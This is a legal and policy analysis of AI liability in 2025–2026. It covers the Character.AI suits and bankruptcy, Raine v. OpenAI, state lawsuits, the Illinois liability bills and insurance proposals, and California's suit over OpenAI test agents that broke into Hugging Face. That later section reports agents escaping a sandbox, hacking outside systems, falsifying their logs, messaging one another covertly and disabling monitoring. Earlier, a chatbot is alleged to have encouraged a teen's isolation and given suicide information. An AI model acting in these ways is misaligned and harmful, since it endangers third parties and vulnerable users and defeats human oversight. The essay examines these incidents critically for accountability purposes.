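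She also let Garcia pursue Google for its alleged role in developing the technology. The founders had argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them personally. Google and Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether any defendant was responsible. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen the case. The companies settled five cases in all without disclosing the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings.

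The settlement therefore created no precedent on causation, but Character.AI had already changed its product. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Those users could still create stories and videos. This was a bigger change than many court orders would have required, and it came before any court had found the company liable. Regulators were also pressing for age checks at the time, so the change can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone.

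### The bankruptcy and the auction

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

Character.AI's operational problems were probably enough to bankrupt it. Citing 404 Media's reporting on Adams's court declaration, Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) puts the company's computing costs at $10 million a month in 2025. Its total revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month, even after cutting staff and switching to cheaper models. According to Koebler's *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the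 Economics of AI Don't Work* (2026), the company told the court that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs. The case is therefore weak evidence that lawsuits destroy promising AI start-ups.

At the auction on 1 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company formed less than three weeks earlier, won the app, the brand and the AI models with a bid of over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay a further $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for some of the company's legal claims. Both sales need the court's approval at a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

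Character.AI had tried to keep secret who was backing the main bidder. The judge required it to name the backer, the investment firm Octave Advisors, before the auction (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) reports that 42 attorneys general object that the app's buyer would also get chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, without having to honour requests to delete them. Rijo's *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia in October set nine conditions for any buyer, but Character.AI's standard sale contract included none of them. The company now says that it will not transfer the accounts or data of users under 18 to the buyer. This meets one of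 the states' main demands, but it depends on Character.AI knowing which users are children.

### What is left for claimants

The two sales would bring in a little over $52 million, including about $45 million in cash. At its August rate of losses, Character.AI would lose between $21 million and $24 million between filing for bankruptcy and 31 December, when it expects to complete the sales. Bankruptcy lawyers and any secured lenders also get paid before people who are suing. Even if the families received all the proceeds, ten verdicts as large as the $6 million award against Meta and YouTube in Los Angeles would exceed them.

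Bankruptcy also stops private lawsuits against the company. A state can continue a case to protect the public, such as the one Kentucky brought against Character.AI in January 2026, but it can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. If the company filed for bankruptcy before paying a family's settlement, the family would have to claim the money alongside the company's other creditors.

Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), so claimants can't simply pursue the app's new owner. Selling on these terms raises the price, since few people would bid for the app if they also had to pay existing claims. But the app can then continue under a new owner while the old company's victims share whatever money remains.

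| Who else might pay | Possible ground | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Helped to develop the technology | Plaintiffs must prove how much it contributed |
| The founders | Took part in unsafe design decisions | Jurisdiction, and proof of what each of them did |
| Investors | Received money that creditors could recover | The company may have been solvent when it paid them |
| Disney | Its own future use of the technology | It did not run the app, and is buying free of earlier claims |
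| The new owner | Harm after it takes over | It is not responsible for earlier harm |
| Character.AI's insurers | Policies covering the period of the harm | Exclusions and limits on cover |

Google is the most valuable defendant for the claimants because it can pay any likely award. In August 2024 it reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's technology, and it rehired the company's founders. The bankruptcy sales would raise about 2 per cent of that sum. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on the drug company Purdue Pharma, a bankruptcy court generally can't protect third parties such as Google from lawsuits unless the claimants agree.

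Investors are much harder to hold accountable because of limited liability. Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million investment in 2023 that valued Character.AI at $1 billion. Character.AI reportedly used Google's money to buy out its investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion. On those terms, investors in the 2023 round more than doubled their money two months before Garcia sued.

Creditors can sometimes recover a payment that a company made when it was insolvent or that left it with too little capital. The federal rule covers only the previous two years, which probably excludes the August 2024 buyout, but state laws often allow four. Federal law also protects many share payments made through banks. A creditor would have a difficult case, especially because Character.AI kept operating for two more years.

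### Raine v. OpenAI

OpenAI is far better able to pay than Character.AI. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Adam had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. His parents allege that the chatbot became his confidant, discouraged him from seeking support from his family, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a note.

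According to the complaint, OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, but nobody intervened and the chatbot never ended the conversations. The Raines also allege that OpenAI shortened safety testing of the model, GPT-4o, to release it before a Google product. They later alleged that the company had relaxed the model's instructions so that it would keep talking about suicide instead of refusing.

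In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it. It also blamed misuse, saying he had bypassed the chatbot's safeguards and used the service without a parent's consent, contrary to its terms.

The history of suicidal thoughts gives OpenAI a substantial defence, since the family has to show that a safer chatbot would probably have made a difference. The argument about misuse is weaker, because a teenager in distress is a foreseeable user of a general-purpose chatbot, and a rule requiring a parent's permission does little if the company doesn't check for it. OpenAI also acknowledged, on the day of the lawsuit, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. This acknowledgement helps the family show that the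 chatbot was defective, but not that the defect caused the death.

Seven more lawsuits followed in California on 6 November 2025, four over suicides and three over delusions and other psychological harm. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman killed by her son, alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid beliefs about her. The estate's case is harder in one respect, because she was not the user and courts are cautious about holding companies liable for a customer's violence. But it may help the estate that she never accepted the terms of use or chose to rely on the chatbot. The estate also sued Microsoft, alleging that it had approved GPT-4o's release despite knowing that testing had been shortened. If that claim succeeded, an investor could be liable for its own part in a release.

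OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. Parents can link their account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. The company also began estimating users' ages from their behaviour. In February 2026 it withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that few people still chose it. That August it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of its protections did not work as intended, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026).

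### Lawsuits by Florida and eight other states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued the company in their own state courts. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’*, explains that the eight states rely on consumer protection law and allege a public nuisance, as New Mexico did against Meta.

These claims avoid the hardest part of the families' cases, because a state can win by proving that OpenAI misled parents about its safety testing. The complaints allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion, and that ChatGPT reinforced users' delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents. Arkansas and Montana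 also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data illegally.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that its version for teenagers limits exposure to content about self-harm, violence and sex. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports the company's statement that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that they spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures are reasonable evidence against the claim that ChatGPT harms most teenagers, but they do little to answer the lawsuits, because a low average is consistent with a small number of vulnerable users talking to it for hours every day.

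Fortune notes that all the allegations may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced the version for teenagers. If so, the improvements could reduce the need for a court order about future conduct, but they would not cancel penalties for past violations.

The states want penalties, damages, deletion of data and changes to how ChatGPT works. They also want to stop OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves, unless the company can give certain assurances about them. This request relates to the states' allegations about OpenAI's agents, including the one that broke into Hugging Face. California has sued separately over the agents.

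A ban on self-improving models would probably hurt OpenAI more than any penalty, because its rivals could go on using AI to improve AI. It is also the remedy the states are least likely to win. Courts normally match an injunction to the violation, and misleading parents in Iowa has little to do with how OpenAI conducts research. A judge would also have to define self-improvement, since a broad definition could cover a developer that uses one model to write code for the next. The states' case for the ban would be stronger if they proved that OpenAI had misled the public about the dangers of that research.

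OpenAI says it wants policies that apply to "the entire AI industry — not just one company". Meta made the same argument after its settlement, and Judge Biedscheid accepted part of it in New Mexico. But a state enforcing existing law can sue only companies it thinks have broken that law, and waiting for a rule that covers every company would leave the first offenders unpunished.

### The Illinois bills

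Legislators in Illinois considered limiting liability for much larger harms. Senate Bill 3444, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026, would have protected developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms". These included the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of more than $1 billion, according to Fortune (2026). The protection would have applied only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety and transparency documents. OpenAI supported the bill, which PPC Land called a notable shift because the company had mostly been defending itself against restrictive bills.

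Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its spokesman on state policy, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, because developers would have remained liable if they were reckless or if their models caused smaller harms. The bill would not have protected OpenAI in a case like Raine. Anthropic instead supported Senate Bill 3261, which relied on safety rules, incident reporting and outside audits.

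Lawmakers were still weighing the two approaches in May, according to Hoodline (2026). Illinois later enacted a frontier AI law that was similar to California's and New York's and much closer to the plan Anthropic had supported than to OpenAI's.

### Limiting liability in return for meeting standards

A good argument for limiting liability is that juries judge a developer's precautions after something terrible has happened, when almost any missing safeguard looks careless. A law that states in advance what developers must do, and shields those that do it from liability, gives companies a clear reason to comply. The threat of further damages adds little if the company couldn't pay them. Uncertain liability could also lead developers to withhold useful products, such as medical chatbots, even when these would save more people than they harmed.

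The United States already makes a similar exchange for vaccines. Since 1986, people injured by common childhood vaccines have applied to a public fund, funded by a tax on each dose, and manufacturers have had broad protection from lawsuits. Congress acted after a wave of litigation drove several manufacturers out of the market.

But a regulator must approve a vaccine before anyone can sell it, and the fund compensates people without making them prove negligence. Senate Bill 3444 provided neither safeguard. A developer would have written its own safety documents, and its victims would have received nothing if it had been careless but not reckless. The threshold also created a strange incentive, because a developer whose careless model seriously injured 99 people could have been sued for all their losses, while one whose model seriously injured 100 could have been protected.

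Standards also go out of date. A developer that has met a published standard has less reason to fix dangers the standard does not cover, whereas the threat of a negligence claim gives it a reason to keep looking for new ones. Legislators could keep some of this pressure by treating compliance as evidence of reasonable care instead of a complete defence. That would give developers less certainty, but it would let a victim prove that the company knew the standard was inadequate.

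### Compulsory insurance

Character.AI could not have paid many large verdicts. A law requiring it to carry, say, $100 million of liability insurance would have given the families a solvent insurer to claim from. The law could also have led the company to change its product earlier, because an insurer that expected to pay for harm to children would probably have charged much more to cover an app without age checks, or refused to cover it.

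A start-up might be unable to afford insurance, although that may be the right result if its product does more harm than it earns. Insurers also usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing. In late 2025, several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. If insurers refused to cover AI, a legal duty to buy insurance would amount to a ban unless the government provided cover itself or required insurers to offer it.

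The nuclear industry shows how compulsory insurance can work for rare disasters. US law requires each nuclear plant to carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion, where the law caps their liability. If five frontier AI developers split the same total cover equally, each would owe up to about $3.2 billion for a rival's accident. This would give them a strong financial reason to monitor each other's safety, but also an excuse to exclude newcomers as too risky.

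No insurance fund could cover a pandemic that killed millions. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil suggests that courts should make developers pay for such risks before a disaster happens, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse. Suppose a careless release has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 million accident and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 million per release. Since the accident happens in only one of every 100 such releases, a court would add $100 million to the damages for the accident to make the developer bear that cost.

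Weil would combine these damages with compulsory insurance, so that a small company could not avoid paying them by going bankrupt. His method would make developers pay for dangerous conduct before a disaster happens, but a court would have to estimate the 1 in 100,000 chance. A tenfold error would change the award from $100 million to $10 million or $1 billion, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of ten.

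## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over its agents

The families suing OpenAI blame a chatbot released to the public. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Four months later, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company under much older laws.

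### The break-in and who disclosed it

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test. About 700 of them joined an attack that lasted roughly two and a half days, and they copied several of Hugging Face's private code repositories.

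Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet connected the attack with its own testing. It disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July and later published a technical report.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs of trouble. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's charitable commitments, lists several that OpenAI has since disclosed. In May, a team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were leaving messages for one another. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". OpenAI has also acknowledged that the software it uses to monitor its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

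### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the Assembly on 10 August that the break-in fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. The law has four categories of "critical safety incident", and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the wording.

| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | Why the break-in missed it |
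|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, "that results in death or bodily injury" | Nobody was hurt |
| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | No sign of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
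| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" | The agents faked parts of their activity logs, but the link to catastrophic risk is debatable |

Without its last five words, the third category would have covered the incident. The fourth comes closer to covering it than Snow's answer suggests. It excludes only deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The state could therefore have argued that agents able to hide their activity and attack an outside company had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Snow's reading is defensible, but a stricter official might have demanded a report.

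A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that legislators had not meant AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents to the state. That is sensible for an ordinary theft of customer data, which other laws already cover. But California's data breach law requires the organisation that lost the data to notify people, not a company whose agents broke in.

Criminal law is also a poor fit, because the main federal hacking law generally requires a person to have acted intentionally, and OpenAI had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had deliberately done the same thing, people would call it cyber-espionage and expect an indictment or sanctions.

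### The investigation and the complaint

Bonta announced an investigation in early September, and his office subpoenaed OpenAI, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) cites a BBC report that this appeared to be the first suit by a US state over the incident. The eight states that sued in October had also raised the danger of OpenAI's agents, but mostly alongside claims about harm to ChatGPT's users.

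California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it. OpenAI had recently admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that the company "thwarted" his investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

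Some of the 80 incidents may have been trivial, so the figure is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). If both counts use a similar definition, the public has seen fewer than a quarter of the cases.

### Deception and public nuisance

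The complaint's title page cites two state laws, neither of which is SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). The other is a public nuisance provision from 1872.

The deception claim looks stronger. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has admitted that its monitors did not run on these tests, which is good evidence against any such assurance. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statements, only that they were likely to mislead people. OpenAI can argue that a general promise of robust safeguards is too vague to be false, so the claim will depend largely on the exact wording.

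The Unfair Competition Law, an older consumer law, also lets Bonta use promises that SB 53 may not cover, because any public statement can count under it. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its published framework, so a company can reduce its exposure by putting less in that document. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Not For Private Gain found the new framework weaker than the company's Preparedness Framework, and noted that the new one largely applies to models deployed outside the company.

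SB 53 could still become relevant because a business practice that breaks another law can also violate the Unfair Competition Law. The Midas Project, which had already complained about GPT-5.3-Codex, complained again in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

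To win on public nuisance, California has to show that the interference is substantial and affects a considerable number of people. The known victims of OpenAI's agents are a few organisations, whereas New Mexico could point to thousands of teenagers already using Meta's apps. Bonta therefore relies on the risk of a future attack, which he argues could affect anything connected to the internet. A danger can be a public nuisance before anyone is hurt, as when a company stores explosives beside houses. But a judge who accepted Bonta's argument would have to decide how likely an attack must be, and the same reasoning could apply to any company that tests hacking tools.

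Part of the complaint is too broad. Bonta criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments, but a developer can't measure how well a model can hack if the model refuses to try. The better criticism is that OpenAI removed the safeguards without properly containing and monitoring the agents.

### What California wants

Bonta is asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible, and for the return of money that people and organisations lost (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls, OpenAI Group.

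If a court held both defendants liable and counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, they would owe a combined $400,000. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions the agents took against Hugging Face, the total would be $85 million. Counting misleading statements could produce a far higher total. In 2022 a California appeals court approved about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

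Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he is challenging, according to the Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Those profits would be hard to calculate, because an experimental model earns nothing before release. The state would have to estimate how much OpenAI saved by supervising its tests less, or how much earlier that let it release its models.

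An order to change how OpenAI tests models could matter more than the money. A judge could enforce a requirement to run monitors on every hacking evaluation or to notify a victim within a fixed number of hours.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying such behaviour. OpenAI also says it has notified the organisations affected.

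The first argument has some basis, since models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. That could help OpenAI show its precautions were no worse than its rivals', although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. But the comparison is no defence to the deception claim, because each company is responsible for what it told the public.

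OpenAI's stronger argument is that it disclosed far more than SB 53 required, and that much of the evidence against it comes from those disclosures. But a company can publish a lot about one incident and still withhold records of others, as Bonta alleges OpenAI did.

### The promises OpenAI made in 2025

California has a second source of authority over OpenAI, because the company began as a nonprofit and the attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. In 2025 OpenAI wanted to reorganise its business as a public benefit corporation, in which investors could hold ordinary shares. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, reviewed the plan. On 27 October Bonta agreed not to object, in return for the commitments OpenAI made in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025).

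The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, was to receive a stake of about 26 per cent, then worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). It also kept the power to appoint the company's directors. The main safety commitments are:

- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity, and not shareholders' profits.
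- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require precautions, including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair can't sit on the company's board.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must supply "timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission".
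- The company must publish a report on that progress at least once a year.

These terms cover model development as well as release, so they apply to the tests that led to the break-in. But they mostly determine who makes safety decisions and for what reasons, and don't set a safety standard. The committee could follow every procedure and still approve a dangerous test. Bonta would need minutes, messages or testimony from inside the company to prove that directors had put profit first.

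Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. This is some evidence that the committee has real influence. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and nothing to show whether the committee knew of the earlier containment failures. In September, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI still had not named a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board.

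Either side can take a dispute over the agreement to San Francisco Superior Court, but the agreement sets no penalties. Unlike Meta's consent judgment, it is a contract, not a court order. Bonta would have to sue, prove a breach and persuade a judge to order OpenAI to comply. The company would be in contempt of court only if it disobeyed that order. Bonta could also investigate the nonprofit's directors under charity law.

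Bonta reserved all his rights, and his decision not to object depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. If the company had misled him, he could try to reopen the restructuring. In May 2026, more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups urged him to revisit the deal, citing evidence from the Musk trial (Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)). But a judge would probably be reluctant to undo a transaction that investors and employees had relied on for a year.

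Enforcing individual promises is more realistic. For instance, Bonta could argue that OpenAI broke its commitment to supply timely information by withholding details of the incidents. OpenAI could reply that the clause concerns preparation for the quarterly meetings and doesn't list any particular records. The agreement also makes the nonprofit pay for the attorney general's outside experts, but only when they review changes such as a sale of the company, not when they investigate a hack.

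### Other states, federal authorities and Australia

Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's Brenna Bird, wrote to Altman in early August telling OpenAI to preserve all materials related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Once a company expects a lawsuit, a court can punish it for destroying evidence, so the letter made it harder for OpenAI to claim later that it had deleted records innocently.

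The states also asked OpenAI to stop advanced hacking evaluations until it could show it controlled them responsibly. A short pause might have prevented another escape, but after a long one, OpenAI and anyone relying on its safety reports would have known less about what its next models could do.

Alabama, which had signed the letter, issued a subpoena on 24 August. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, is examining whether OpenAI's safeguards violated the state's law on deceptive trade practices (Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026)). Montana and Iowa were among the eight states that sued OpenAI in October. The FTC's demand for documents that month, sent to both OpenAI and Anthropic, also covered security incidents. Mission Local reported that members of Congress asked OpenAI for important records "to little avail".

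In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear of it until September, the longest known delay in telling a government. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". By November the government was planning a crackdown on AI, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

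Even after a minor breach, the victim may need quick notice to close a weakness before someone else finds it. OpenAI has since proposed a duty in California to give victims prompt written notice, which would address this problem if it applied to victims abroad. However, the duty would start only once OpenAI knew about a breach, and the company did not recognise its own agents' attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face had announced it.

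### What regulators can learn from a company's records

Outside investigators can reduce a regulator's dependence on a company, but OpenAI chose what its investigators could examine. It let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked. They could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether managers had ignored a warning, which is central to Bonta's case.

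OpenAI may be unable to supply a complete record even if it wants to. The agents falsified some of their logs, and in early July the company erased the agents' message board as a side effect of repairing a server. In October it reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), METR has told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test. If the monitoring system misses an escape, a subpoena will not produce a record of it.

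Victims hold the best independent evidence. Hugging Face had logs of the attack on its own servers, so regulators can compare them with OpenAI's account. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed. But victims' evidence is useful only if they notice the intrusion and someone traces it to a developer, and small organisations are less likely to do either.

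The lawsuit could give Bonta more information than his subpoenas did. Once a case is under way, his lawyers can question employees under oath, demand internal messages and ask the judge to penalise OpenAI for withholding them. OpenAI will probably try to protect trade secrets and legal advice. The process could take years, and by early December the case was less than three weeks old.

Regulators also need staff who can understand what they receive. California's attorney general is building in-house expertise through an AI oversight programme, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. The state competes with developers for such people. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on carrying out SB 53, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser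 has joined OpenAI. Experts who move between companies and the state can help officials ask better questions, but an official who hopes for a job at a developer may be less willing to press that company.

Punishing OpenAI could also discourage other developers from looking for incidents. As of July, only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier developers had disclosed that models had escaped containment. A company that never counted its losses of control would have had no figure to give Bonta. He could reduce this problem by seeking much larger penalties for concealing an incident than for having one.

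American aviation offers a model for leniency toward people who report their own mistakes. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though not if the violation was deliberate or involved an accident or a crime. Pilots have good reason to report because air traffic controllers may have seen the mistake. A developer whose agent leaves a stranger's server unnoticed has much less to fear from staying silent, so leniency would work better if regulators could also inspect developers' logs without warning.
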